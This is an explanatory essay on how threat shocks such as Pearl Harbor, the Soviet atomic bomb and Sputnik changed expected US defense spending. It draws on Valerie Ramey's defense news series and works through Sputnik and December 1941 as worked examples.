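# Threat shocks and national mobilization, from Pearl Harbor and Sputnik to DeepSeek

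## What is a threat shock, and how can the spending it causes be measured?

A threat shock is a sudden event that makes a government or public believe a rival or danger is much more serious than they had thought. American examples include the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949, the North Korean invasion of South Korea in 1950 and the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek caused similar alarm with AI models that came close to the best American ones. Federal spending rose very sharply after some of these events and hardly at all after others. Explaining the difference requires measuring how much spending each event caused, which can be far less than the spending that followed it.

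The Korean War shows how fast expectations about defense spending can change. Before the invasion, Business Week's forecasters expected American defense spending to stay at about $15 billion a year. North Korean troops attacked on June 25, 1950, and in its July 1 issue the magazine predicted more money for arms even if the Communists backed down. The forecast is one of hundreds that the economist Valerie Ramey (2016) collected from the press and annotated in *Defense News Shocks, 1889*.

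A mobilization is a rapid, government-directed shift of money, workers and industry toward meeting a threat. In January 1951 the Truman administration decided to mobilize at roughly 40 percent of an all-out effort. By July about 11 percent of the economy was going into defense, and Business Week expected the share to almost double within a year.

A threat shock does not always lead a country to mobilize, even when it has the latent capacity to do so. Latent capacity means resources that are available but not yet used for mobilization, such as idle workers, idle plant and unused borrowing power. In June 1954, while the US government debated whether to intervene in Indochina, officials thought the economy could absorb up to $15 billion of extra military demand without strain. Congress voted no increase, a truce followed in July, and the capacity remained unused.

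### From request to payment

Defense money passes through four stages, and the figure for a program can differ greatly from one stage to another. The first stage is the president's budget request, which is a proposal and releases no money. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the April 2026 request would add $2.4 trillion over ten years to discretionary defense outlays, which Congress controls through yearly votes.

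Congress then passes an appropriation, which is permission to spend. CBO uses the broader term "budget authority" for the amount an agency may commit. A separate authorization act can create a defense program and even specify an amount for it, but the money normally has to come from an appropriation act.

Next, the Defense Department signs a contract. Budget analysts call this an obligation because it commits the government to pay. An agency must often make the obligation within one or several years or lose the funds. The outlay, which is the payment itself, comes last. Budget tables group these amounts by fiscal year (FY), which ran from July to June until 1976 and is named for the year in which it ends. Sputnik was launched in October 1957, about three months into FY1958.

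The last two stages can be years apart. At the start of a big buildup, the Pentagon spends months deciding what weapons it needs and more time choosing contractors, who then draw the money slowly. *Why Does GDP Move Before Government Spending?* (Briganti, Brunet and Sellemi, 2026) measures this delay. In data from after 2000, the average dollar of defense procurement is in a contract that lasts 4.2 years. From 1947 to 2019, contract awards come about three quarters before the defense purchases in the national accounts. Part of this gap arises because government statisticians count an unfinished bomber among the manufacturer's inventories and move it to government purchases only on delivery. In the summer of 1950, contract awards jumped at once, while recorded purchases climbed gradually.

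Some appropriated money is never spent. Between July 1940 and August 1945, Congress appropriated $417 billion for war, and the government had spent about $290 billion of it when Japan surrendered. The mobilization is therefore more than 40% larger when measured by appropriations than by payments up to that date.

### Why later outlays are the wrong measure

Some of the rise in outlays after a threat shock comes from decisions made before it, so the rise doesn't measure the shock's effect alone. Because of the delays between budget authority and payment, outlays in any year include payments on decisions that are several years old. CBO (2024) projects outlays with what it calls a waterfall model, which carries money from each year's budget authority into later years.

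Some of the increase in spending after Sputnik went to missiles the Pentagon already meant to buy and to recession relief, so attributing the whole increase to the launch would overstate its effect. In August 1956, more than a year before the launch, Business Week expected military spending to climb from $36.5 billion in FY1957 to about $37.5 billion in FY1958, with a further rise likely after that, largely because missiles and electronics were becoming more advanced. In February 1957 the secretary of defense, Charles Wilson, forecast at least another $1 billion for FY1959. By August the Pentagon was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $42 billion, some $4 billion above plan, and had been ordered to bring that rate back down. In June 1958, Business Week attributed the coming rise in federal spending mainly to the administration's effort to end a recession, and only partly to the space race.

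The same error can also occur when spending falls. When the fighting in Korea stopped in the summer of 1953, Business Week expected defense spending to drop from about $53 billion a year to $35 billion within two years. Ramey did not count that drop as an effect of the truce, because planners had scheduled it long before.

### Measuring news instead of payments

The historian needs the difference between the spending people expected just before the event and the spending they expected just after it. Ramey (2011), in *Identifying Government Spending Shocks*, built a series of such differences, which she calls defense news. Each quarter's defense news shock is the amount by which foreign events changed people's expectations of future government defense spending.

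She wanted to find out how government spending affects the economy, so she had to date each change correctly. Firms and households respond to a buildup when they hear of it, often well before the Treasury pays. Standard statistical methods look for unexpected jumps in recorded spending, and for the Korean War they find a large one in the first quarter of 1951. But the rise was already expected by then, because Business Week had been forecasting it for months. Its August 1950 forecast was correct through fiscal year 1952, and its September forecast was correct through fiscal year 1954.

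Ramey read the press quarter by quarter. Her main source for most of the years after 1939 was Business Week, because its writers often gave detailed dollar predictions. She used newspapers for earlier years and relied on them again after 2001. She mostly avoided government documents because some came out too late and officials had at times deliberately understated the cost of military actions, but she used the official budget where the press was ambiguous. Professional economic forecasters did not look far enough ahead to be much help.

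For each quarter with relevant news she set the new forecast beside the old one, year by year, and took the difference. She then converted the differences to a present discounted value, which is the worth today of a stream of future payments, with later payments counted for less according to the interest rate. In symbols:

**Defense news shock = Σ (new forecastₜ − old forecastₜ) / (1 + i)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, 2, … T**

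t counts fiscal years from the current one, T is the last year people were looking ahead to, and i is the interest rate. Ramey used the rate on three-year Treasury bonds at the time, or on long-term government bonds for years before the early 1950s. Discounting matters because spending $5 billion three years from now burdens taxpayers less than spending it today. To compare events decades apart, she also divided each shock by the size of the economy.

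Some sums in the series are small. The earliest, for the spring of 1890, is $14 million, the present value at 3.5 percent interest of spending about $3 million a year for five years on three battleships.

### The Sputnik quarter

Ramey dates the Sputnik shock to the fourth quarter of 1957. The old forecast holds military spending flat through FY1961 at the administration's ceiling of $38 billion. The new forecast draws on Business Week reports from mid-November to the end of the year. The magazine expected spending of about $38.6 billion for the year in progress and around $40 billion for the next, while administration sources spoke of $42 billion to $43 billion in three years. Ramey used $41.5 billion for FY1960 and $43 billion for FY1961, with an interest rate of 3.7 percent.

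| Fiscal year | Old forecast ($bn) | New forecast ($bn) | Change ($bn) | Divide by | Value in late 1957 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 38.0 | 38.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1959 | 38.0 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 1.037 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | 38.0 | 41.5 | 3.5 | 1.037² = 1.075 | 3.3 |
| 1961 | 38.0 | 43.0 | 5.0 | 1.037³ = 1.115 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **152.0** | **163.1** | **11.1** | | **10.3** |

The government expected to spend $163.1 billion on the military over these four years. The old forecast already included $152 billion of that. The remaining $11.1 billion is the news, or $10.3 billion after discounting.

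### How far to trust the figure

Ramey describes the series as an approximation that required many judgment calls, and the Sputnik entry contains a large one. An old forecast of a flat $38 billion is a fair reading of policy in October 1957, when the administration was still defending that ceiling, but it is harder to defend for the later years because Pentagon officials had said in November 1956 that they expected rises of at least $1 billion a year for three years. If the old forecast had climbed by $1 billion a year from $38 billion, the same new forecasts would give a Sputnik entry of only about $4.8 billion. The Gaither committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, thought the country must spend around $44 billion in each of 1960 and 1961, and putting those numbers into the table gives about $13.5 billion. Ramey had good reason to leave them out, since they were a recommendation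 rather than a prediction. Still, a range from $4.8 billion to $13.5 billion is wide for a single event with unusually good press coverage.

The assumed horizon makes even more difference. For most events Ramey assumed that the public looked no more than three to five years ahead, and for Sputnik she counted four. For the Korean War she counted ten, based on press reports like one from September 1950 in which officials guessed that high spending would last "maybe for a decade, maybe a generation." But in January 1958 Business Week wrote that the post-Sputnik rise might well continue into the mid-1960s. Giving Sputnik ten years too, by extending the last $5 billion increase through FY1967, would raise its value from $10.3 billion to about $34 billion. Korea's first quarter would still be more than five times as large, so the ranking would stay the same, but the ratio would be much smaller.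 Any comparison that relies on exact ratios in this series is therefore suspect.

Ramey dates events only by quarter and moved those from the last week or two of a quarter into the next one, which is why the invasion of June 25, 1950 appears under the third quarter. Each quarter has a single number that covers everything assigned to it. The number for Pearl Harbor also covers the German attacks on American ships that autumn, when estimates of defense costs were already soaring. In the Sputnik quarter, Business Week first reported no drastic change in the missile program, then called a sharp rise in spending unlikely, and in mid-November reported that Eisenhower had committed the country to one. By then a second Sputnik had gone up. The quarterly number cannot show how much of the change was due to the first satellite, the second, or the political argument that followed.

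The series records forecasts of spending, and when a forecast proves too high, a negative entry later corrects it. This happened several times in 1952 and 1953, when Washington stretched out and cut the Korean buildup. The entry for the first quarter of a shock can therefore overstate what the government finally spent. Ramey found that her news series accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in the growth of defense spending per person from 1939 to 2008, but about 8 percent from 1955 to 2008, which leaves out the Second World War and Korea. Sputnik falls in this later period, so the series is a poor guide to the spending that followed it.

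Other economists have tested Ramey's series. Ben Zeev and Pappa (2014), in *Chronicle of a War Foretold*, used statistical methods instead of press forecasts. They looked for shocks that had no immediate effect on defense spending but best explained its movements over the next five years. These shocks correlate strongly with Ramey's news, which supports her series as a whole more than any single entry in it. Perotti (2011), in *Expectations and Fiscal Policy*, objected that her finding of negative economic effects from defense shocks disappears when two quarters of the Second World War or the Korean War are excluded. His objection concerns the economic effects of the spending, not her estimates of how much spending people expected.

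The last limit is that the forecasts Ramey collected are overwhelmingly about the armed forces and aid to allies, although she set out to measure government spending that changed because of foreign political events. She made exceptions for two large programs outside the defense budget, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the mission to the moon. Spending on schools, universities and civilian laboratories is mostly missing, even where a foreign scare led Congress to approve it. The $10.3 billion figure for Sputnik covers only direct military spending.

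## How much of America's Second World War mobilization did Pearl Harbor cause?

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, the United States had been rearming for a year and a half, since Germany conquered France in the spring of 1940. *Rounding Out Defense Organization*, a chapter of the federal Budget Bureau's history of the war, puts war spending that December at almost $2 billion a month, more than the government had spent on defense in all of fiscal year 1940. By October 1941, press forecasts already accounted for about two-thirds of what the government went on to spend from fiscal year 1942 to 1945. Estimates of how much the attack added depend mainly on which forecast from the last weeks of peace serves as the baseline.

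### The build-up before the attack

The outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939 hardly changed American plans. Ramey puts its effect at $0.7 billion, which raised the forecast for yearly defense spending to about $2 billion. Germany's offensive in the west, which began on May 10, 1940, had a far larger effect. President Roosevelt raised the defense program for the coming fiscal year to $3.5 billion in May and to $5 billion in June. In the week France surrendered, Business Week forecast spending of as much as $10 billion a year from July 1941, when it expected factories to have learned to mass-produce planes and tanks. The magazine had warned in May that a major war would cost four to six times the $3.5 billion then planned, or 20 to 30 percent of peacetime national income.

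Ramey's entry for the second quarter of 1940 is $31.6 billion. It consists of $3 billion more for FY1941 and $10 billion for each of the next three years, discounted at 2.4 percent. She subtracted the old $2 billion forecast from the first year only. If people had expected $2 billion a year to continue, the entry should be about $26 billion, still about 37 times the entry for the outbreak of the war.

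Expectations rose again that December, when government economists put the next year's armament needs at $15 billion instead of $10 billion, a third of it for Britain. In March 1941 Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act, which let the president supply arms to countries whose defense he considered vital to that of the United States. The first request was for $7 billion, and Ramey entered that sum. The program eventually cost far more. The economic historian Christopher Tassava puts the total at about $32.5 billion in goods by 1945, of which $13.8 billion went to Britain and $9.5 billion to the Soviet Union.

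The biggest rise in expected defense spending before the autumn of 1941 came in the second quarter. Germany overran the Balkans in April and attacked Crete in May, and on May 27 Roosevelt proclaimed a national emergency. Business Week now forecast defense spending of about $16 billion in 1941 and nearly $24 billion in 1942. Ramey carried the $24 billion annual figure forward through 1944 and calculated a shock of $44.3 billion.

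| Quarter | Main news | Defense news shock ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940, second | Fall of France | 31.6 |
| 1940, fourth | Larger program, including arms for Britain | 4.9 |
| 1941, first | Lend-Lease | 7.0 |
| 1941, second | German advances and the national emergency | 44.3 |
| 1941, fourth | Autumn forecasts and Pearl Harbor | 97.0 |
| 1942, second | Higher forecasts of war production | 29.0 |
| 1942, third | Higher production and a longer war | 66.2 |

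The first four entries add up to $87.8 billion, but some of the money is counted twice. The 1940 entry already included $10 billion for 1944, and the spring 1941 entry counted all $24 billion forecast for 1944 as new. Removing this overlap, along with the $2 billion a year that people expected before France fell, leaves about $73 billion. That is about eleven times what the government spent on defense in FY1941, when the country was still at peace.

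The Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1941), a weekly government bulletin, reported that officials had committed $47.7 billion of defense money between June 1940 and November 30, 1941, but had paid out only $14.3 billion by mid-December. Much of the money that reached factories in the first months of the war therefore paid for orders the government had placed before Pearl Harbor.

### Taking apart the $97 billion

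The entry for the fourth quarter of 1941 is larger than the previous four combined, but Ramey's worksheets show that Pearl Harbor did not cause all of it. She compared forecasts from August 1941 with those made after the attack, and she recorded two intermediate forecasts from September and October.

| Forecast made in | FY1942 ($bn) | FY1943 ($bn) | FY1944 ($bn) | FY1945 ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Rise ($bn) |
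|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 92 | |
| September 1941 | 20 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 128 | 36 |
| October 1941 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 170 | 42 |
| December 1941, after the attack | | | | | about 193 | 23 |

The total rise is $101 billion before discounting, and $78 billion of it came before the attack. The September increase is counted in this quarter only because it came so near the end of the previous one. The December total comes from a New York Times report of December 13, in which some senators guessed that the war might cost $200 billion in all. Ramey subtracted the $6.6 billion already spent in FY1941. A guess by unnamed senators is weak evidence for such an important number, though the budget Roosevelt proposed in January was consistent with it.

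Several things pushed the forecasts up in October. A German submarine had attacked the American destroyer Kearny, two more American ships had sunk, and an American mission had returned from Moscow with encouraging reports on the Soviet Union's ability to hold out. Business Week wrote that Washington was now discussing $50 billion a year "not as the desirable goal, but as an inescapable necessity." A year earlier the government had been considering $10 billion.

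### The Victory Program

The autumn forecasts were based on a staff study of what it would take to defeat Germany and its allies. *The Victory Program*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, traces the study to a memorandum that Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote on April 18, 1941. Congress had by then paid for enough factory capacity to build 3,400 planes a month and to equip 4 million soldiers. Patterson pointed out that nobody had decided whether this was enough to win a war, and that without that decision his office could not tell industry what to build. On July 9 Roosevelt ordered the Army and Navy to work out the production needed to defeat the country's "potential enemies." At the end of August he enlarged the request and set a deadline of September 10.

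Major Albert Wedemeyer of the Army's War Plans Division did most of the work. He first calculated the Army's maximum size by subtracting the men whom industry and the Navy would need from the number of able-bodied men in the country. He and his colleagues then looked for a strategy that an army within this limit could carry out, worked out which units the strategy required, listed the equipment for those units, and converted the list into production targets. The study assumed that the United States would already be fighting, and that its forces could not be ready for large operations before July 1, 1943.

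Wedemeyer planned for an army of 8,795,658 men, and the actual Army peaked at about 8.3 million in 1945. His figure was close because he assumed the country would draft nearly every fit man it could spare, and it did. He was much further off on how the Army would use them. His plan called for 215 divisions, and the Army formed 91. The overestimate was still useful because it raised the targets for equipment, and Allied divisions used much of the equipment that American divisions did not.

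The planners estimated a cost of $150 billion over 24 to 30 months. By Ramey's figures, the government spent about $135 billion in calendar years 1942 and 1943 and would have passed $150 billion around the end of February 1944. That was about 26 months after the planners' starting point, within the range they had estimated.

The program was supposed to be secret, but its outline was public before the attack. On October 24, New Zealand's Southland Times relayed a New York Times report that the new target was 125,000 aircraft, up from 50,000 in the 1940 program (*America's 'Victory' Programme*, 1941). Someone then leaked the plan itself to Senator Burton Wheeler, who opposed entering the war. According to *The Victory Plan / AWPD-1*, Wheeler gave it to the Chicago Tribune, which published it on December 4.

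The Victory Program is the clearest case in this history of a ready plan, a program costed or drafted before a shock that a government can adopt quickly afterward. When the attack came, officials already had estimates of how large an army the country needed and what it would cost.

### How firm were the October forecasts?

However, a plan doesn't commit money as a budget does, and the $50 billion forecast deserves some suspicion. One of its main advocates was Stacy May, chief of research and statistics at the Office of Production Management, which then directed defense production. In The Pittsburgh Press' *U.S. could beat Nazis with hike in arms output* (1941), May urged the country to make $50 billion a year its goal and to put half its productive capacity into arms. He said this was double the peak rate expected under the existing program, which would be reached in the autumn of 1942. Defense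 was taking about 15 percent of national income at the time and would level off at 25 to 27 percent under that program.

May was describing what the government should do. For Sputnik, Ramey left out the Gaither committee's figures because they were a recommendation, and by that standard some of the October increase looks doubtful too. The cases differ somewhat, since Business Week presented the higher figure as something officials had come to accept. But five weeks later, on November 29, the magazine published a table with more cautious figures, which put defense output at $28 billion in 1942 and at least $42 billion in 1943.

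The estimated effect of the attack depends heavily on which of three baselines is used. If people really expected $50 billion a year, the attack added $23 billion. If they expected only the program that officials were carrying out, with a peak of about $25 billion a year, the attack accounts for nearly the whole $101 billion. The November table falls between the two. Converting it to fiscal years and holding the 1943 figure constant through FY1945 gives a baseline of about $140 billion, which means the attack added about $54 billion.

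The November table is the best of the three because it is the latest and is a prediction. It probably somewhat overstates the attack's effect, since Business Week called its 1943 figure a minimum and counted output, which may leave out some military costs such as soldiers' pay. Pearl Harbor probably caused between 25% and 50% of the rise in expected spending that Ramey's series assigns to the quarter of the attack.

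### What the attack changed

The first change was political. Congress declared war on Japan the next day, and Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans approved while 2 percent did not. In the same round of polling, 65 percent expected the war to be difficult and 51 percent expected it to be long.

The second was that the argument over the Victory Program stopped. Business Week wrote on December 13 that the outbreak of war had removed all questions about it. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for $53 billion in war spending in FY1943, more than twice the amount he planned for FY1942. A War Production Board paper from early 1942, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, set a goal of $40 billion in war output that year and promised half of the nation's resources to the war. May had proposed that share in October, when the official plan was for about a quarter. The paper's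 explanation is that December 7 and the events after it had supplied "both the urgent necessity and the will."

The government also took much more control of the economy. Before the attack, Business Week had expected Congress to pass a weak price-control law, and to do so late. A week after the attack, administration leaders thought they would get most of what they wanted. By the end of January 1942 the controls reached retail shops, and the magazine described the result as a "close-to-all-out managed economy." In December officials took control of imports of copper, chromium, tungsten and other metals, and required manufacturers to accept orders with a government priority rating ahead of orders without one. Labor and management agreed to give up strikes and lockouts for the rest of the war. In January the War Production Board replaced the Office of Production Management.

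Civilian car production shows the change most plainly. In the spring of 1941 manufacturers had agreed to make 20 percent fewer cars in the 1942 model year, and in August officials announced further cuts to take effect by the end of November. These measures still left a large civilian industry, but by late March 1942 it had stopped making passenger cars altogether. Cars mattered more than any other product because the factories that made them could produce so much war material. Walter Wheeler of the Office of Production Management estimated in December 1941 that 15 durable goods industries could make $3.9 billion worth of war material a year if they cut normal production to half its 1939 level. The car industry accounted for about $2.5 billion of that.

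Tire rationing had a different cause. The United States imported close to 98 percent of its crude rubber from the Far East, and the Japanese offensive there threatened the supply. Even a country with no plans to mobilize would have had to respond. From January 5, 1942, most private motorists could not buy new tires.

Expected spending kept rising in 1942, and the two entries for that year, neither of which resulted from a single event, together nearly equal the one for the quarter of Pearl Harbor. The second-quarter entry is $29 billion because the forecast for 1943 rose from about $60 billion to about $75 billion, and Ramey assumed that the rise would carry over into 1944. Factories were then turning out weapons faster than even experts in mass production had thought possible. In the third quarter the forecast for 1943 and 1944 rose to $90 billion. News from the front was bad that summer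 and people stopped expecting an early victory, so Ramey also raised the figure for 1945 from $50 billion to $90 billion. That change accounts for more than half of the third-quarter entry of $66.2 billion.

Whether Pearl Harbor caused these revisions depends partly on how we define a cause. They would not have happened in 1942 if the United States had stayed out of the war. But they also reflected how the war went and how much American industry could produce, which nobody could have known on December 7.

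### Idle workers, idle plants and unused credit

The United States could expand its military so fast partly because so much of its economy was idle in 1940. *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, by the economists Robert Gordon and Krenn, estimates a gap of 21.9 percent in the first quarter of 1939 between what the economy produced and what it could have produced at a normal level of employment. Business Week observed in March 1940 that American companies had spare capacity for war orders, as they had not in the First World War.

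Rearmament put much of this capacity to use before the attack. Between June 1940 and October 1941, nonfarm employment rose by 14 percent, or about 5 million people. Employment in 18 defense industries rose by 69 percent. Gordon and Krenn estimate that by the last quarter of 1941 the economy was producing slightly more than its normal potential.

Shortly before Pearl Harbor, the United States still had reserves of labor and factories for war production. The Office for Emergency Management counted 3.9 million people out of work in November 1941, or about 7 percent of the labor force. Wheeler told a House committee that war orders before the attack had been too few to use all the qualified plants. He said only one industry, the makers of domestic washing and ironing machines, had converted as a whole, and it was going to make machine-gun mounts. These facts are compatible with an output gap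 of zero, since "normal" potential includes the output of factories that make washing machines. In wartime the government could go beyond that normal level by lengthening the working week and taking plants away from civilian production, which it did mostly after the attack.

The government's finances had the most room to expand. Federal taxes were less than 7 percent of GDP in 1940, and federal debt held by the public was 44 percent. The table combines Ramey's figures for actual defense outlays with percentages from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which uses Treasury and White House budget data.

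| Fiscal year | Defense outlays ($bn) | Defense outlays (% of GDP) | Federal receipts (% of GDP) | Debt held by the public (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 44.2 |
| 1941 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 42.3 |
| 1942 | 24.5 | 17.8 | 10.1 | 47.0 |
| 1943 | 63.8 | 37.0 | 13.3 | 70.9 |
| 1944 | 77.4 | 37.8 | 20.9 | 88.3 |

Other series differ slightly, but the pattern is the same. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1992* gives $25.7 billion for FY1942 and $79.1 billion for FY1944, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts defense above 40 percent of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. Defense outlays quadrupled in the year after the fall of France. They nearly quadrupled again in FY1942, which began five months before Pearl Harbor. The largest rise in dollars came in FY1943, the first fiscal year that began after the attack. Taxes rose as well, but the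 government still borrowed the equivalent of 30 percent of GDP in FY1943.

The earlier build-up made the money voted after the attack more useful. In December 1941, new arms plants were under construction, more than 2 million people were in the Army and Navy, and factories were delivering 2,200 planes a month. *Rounding Out Defense Organization* suggests that without this head start, American forces might have landed in North Africa in late 1943 instead of 1942, and in Western Europe in 1945 instead of 1944. This is a government agency's speculation about the value of its own government's policy, but a year's delay is plausible given how long a munitions plant takes to build.

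### Would Congress have paid for the program without the attack?

There is a good argument that all of this understates Pearl Harbor's importance, because without the attack a divided Congress would never have paid for an army of 8.8 million men. Forecasts and staff studies did not commit the country to anything, and the Victory Program was a plan for a war that many Americans did not want to enter. In April 1941, 81 percent told Gallup they would vote to stay out of the war against Germany and Italy. The historian Eric Rauchway notes in *Historians and the isolationists* that answers to this question moved only slightly during the year. On August 12 the House voted by 203 to 202 to keep drafted men in the Army beyond their original twelve months. In November it voted by only 212 to 194 to loosen the Neutrality Act so that American merchant ships could arm themselves and carry goods to countries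 at war.

Poll answers depended heavily on the question. The same April survey found that 68 percent would favor going to war if there were no other way to defeat Germany and Italy. *Gallup Polls (1941)* reports that in September, 70 percent thought defeating Germany was more important than staying out of the war, and 62 percent approved of the Navy shooting at German warships on sight. Most people also expected the country to enter the war, whether or not they wanted it to. The Pittsburgh Press (1941) reported that this share had risen from 32 percent in February 1940 to 65 percent after the fall of France and 80 percent by April 1941. The Los Angeles Times' *A SUNDAY IN DECEMBER* reports that in late November, 52 percent expected war with Japan soon. The place and timing of the attack surprised Americans, but a majority had already expected war.

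Members of Congress were split over sending American soldiers to fight, but hardly split at all over buying weapons. Two weeks after the House voted by a margin of one to extend the draft, an act providing more than $6 billion for defense took effect, and another in October provided almost $6 billion. On December 5, two days before Pearl Harbor, the House passed a further defense appropriation by 310 votes to 5, according to the congressional voting database Voteview (*77th Congress > House > Vote 76*). Senator Arthur Capper opposed the draft extension because he feared that the men would go to fight abroad, but he said in the same speech that he was "strongly for national defense."

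Before the attack, Congress had already provided most of the money the government could spend in the near future. Authorizations since June 1940 came to $74.5 billion by December 15. Even if that total includes all of the roughly $10 billion that the Senate approved in the week of the attack, about $64 billion had been authorized earlier, and some $50 billion of this was still unspent. The government spent about $17 billion in the rest of FY1942, all of which it could have paid without another vote.

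The objection is therefore wrong about FY1942 but much stronger about later years. Existing plans would have raised defense to about a quarter of national income and no further. Going beyond that meant closing civilian industries, which many people in business and government were still resisting in the autumn of 1941. *Rounding Out Defense Organization* reports that some opposed an October order to expand steel capacity by 10 million tons a year because they feared being left with useless mills if war did not come. That summer, the Army's planners had complained of working from a "more or less nebulous national policy," because nobody had decided how far the country would go to defeat the Axis.

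The government spent about $225 billion on the war from FY1943 to FY1945. As a rough comparison, spending at the planned peak of $25 billion a year would have come to $75 billion, a third of that. Business Week's November forecast, extended in the same way as before, implies about $119 billion, or a little over half. The lower figure is hard to believe, because officials had raised their targets after nearly every German success since May 1940 and would probably have raised them again. But spending much above the higher figure would have required the United States to become a full belligerent, with millions of soldiers to pay, transport and supply.

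The United States might have entered the war even without Pearl Harbor. American destroyers were already exchanging fire with German submarines in the Atlantic, and relations with Japan were close to breaking. But when a submarine torpedoed the destroyer Reuben James while Congress was debating the Neutrality Act, the final House vote was still close and no declaration of war followed. Without Pearl Harbor, the country would very probably have kept building up its arms, and by 1943 it might have been spending $35 billion to $40 billion a year on its military. It needed a war to reach the $77 billion of FY1944, and no smaller incident had been enough to start one in the autumn of 1941.

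## Why did the Soviet atomic bomb leave the defense budget flat until the Korean War?

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The CIA had thought the American monopoly would probably last until mid-1953. Even so, the White House went on to plan a smaller defense budget. Expected spending began to rise steeply only in the summer of 1950, after North Korea invaded South Korea.

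### Detection and announcement

On September 3 an Air Force weather plane made a routine flight from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive debris. After it landed, technicians found traces of debris on the filters. According to Burr (2009), who published declassified records of the episode, this was the 112th alert from the American detection system, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. American and British planes then went up to collect more air samples. The Navy found debris in rainwater that it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington. Chemists at a private contractor and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory agreed that the material came from a recent nuclear explosion. The Air Force concluded that the bomb had used plutonium and had gone off between August 27 and 30.

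Truman told the public about the Soviet test on September 23, 1949 (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). History News Network reports that the White House wanted to speak before the Kremlin could boast of its success. But Stalin's government had intended to stay quiet, to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons program.

Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts had repeated their estimate that the Soviets would have their first atomic bomb in mid-1953. The agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee in October that the error was only a "few months," because the analysts had also called mid-1950 possible. A Republican senator on the committee called the estimate a "very bad mis-estimate."

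### The budget after the bomb

At first Business Week expected the Soviet bomb to bring more money for defense. On October 1 it reported that a House effort to cut arms aid to Europe had collapsed, and it expected the Senate to stop resisting an extra $800 million for aircraft. It even thought Truman might give in the following year and accept the larger Air Force that Congress wanted.

Truman lowered the ceiling on military spending. In December 1948 he had held it to $15 billion, when his secretary of defense, James Forrestal, wanted at least $17.5 billion. In late November 1949 Business Week reported that the Pentagon had agreed to a ceiling of $13 billion, which Truman had set some weeks earlier. The magazine expected Congress to let the draft expire in 1950. On Christmas Eve, three months after the announcement of the Soviet bomb, it wrote that defense planning now reflected "less fear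 of early war."

Ramey records the lower ceiling as a defense news shock of −$2 billion for the fourth quarter of 1949, which counts only one year of it. If people expected the ceiling to last four years, the shock should be about −$7.7 billion. The Soviet bomb failed to prevent the cut but did not cause it, since a more dangerous Soviet Union gave nobody a reason to want a smaller military.

The defense budget stayed flat partly because officials did not expect a Soviet attack soon, and the United States still had far more atomic weapons. In February 1950 Business Week described relations with Moscow as tense but not alarming and expected no quick rise in military spending. Truman also cared a great deal about keeping spending down. In the 1948 campaign he had spoken of cutting defense to between $5 billion and $7 billion a year. His new secretary of defense, Louis Johnson, had promised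 to stay within the spending ceiling and enforced it on the armed services. Finally, the most obvious response to the Soviet bomb was to build better American ones, and the government could begin that work without enlarging the Army or Navy.

### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb fuses hydrogen atoms and can be far more powerful than an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 1998) describes an intense debate among officials and scientists that winter over whether to develop one. The Joint Chiefs, who head the armed services, wanted research to begin at once. Doubters cited the cost, the uncertain chance of success and the moral consequences.

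Truman gave the question to a committee of three: Johnson, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, later recalled that the deciding question was whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb too. When Truman heard in January 1950 that it could, he approved work toward a test but did not decide what would follow. He announced on January 31 that the commission would continue its work on all atomic weapons, including the "so-called hydrogen or superbomb."

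In October 1949, Truman also approved an expansion of uranium and plutonium production for bombs, although officials had been preparing it since before the Soviet test. The biggest new weapons plants came later, in the build-up that followed the invasion of South Korea.

On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also sent Acheson and Johnson a secret letter telling them to reconsider American aims in peace and war, given the atomic bombs the Soviet Union would soon have and the hydrogen bombs it might have. They responded in April with NSC-68, a report to the National Security Council (NSC), the committee of senior officials that advises the president on foreign and military policy.

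### The argument of NSC-68

Nitze and a small group from the State and Defense Departments wrote the report in about six weeks. Their central argument was about what would happen as the Soviet stockpile grew. American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 45 to 90 by mid-1952 and 200 by mid-1954. The group assumed that about half of the bombs would reach their targets. They treated 1954 as the year of danger because about 100 bombs could then hit the United States, enough to seriously damage the country.

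*United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* (Nitze, 1950) argues that American atomic weapons would no longer make up for weakness on the ground once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind. In it, the Joint Chiefs judge that Soviet forces could already overrun nearly all of Western Europe. The threat of atomic retaliation had so far discouraged them from trying, but Soviet retaliatory power would make that threat less believable. If the Soviet Union then attacked somewhere on a small scale, the United States would have to accept the loss or start a war that might destroy its own cities. NSC 68 concludes that the country needed enough conventional forces to fight a limited attack without using atomic weapons.

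NSC-68 considered four policies. Continuing with existing programs would let the balance of power shift slowly toward Moscow. Withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere would leave Europe and Asia to the Soviet Union, which would then have greater resources than the United States. A surprise attack on the Soviet Union would be morally repugnant and would probably not force it to surrender. That left a rapid build-up of military, political and economic strength by the United States and its allies.

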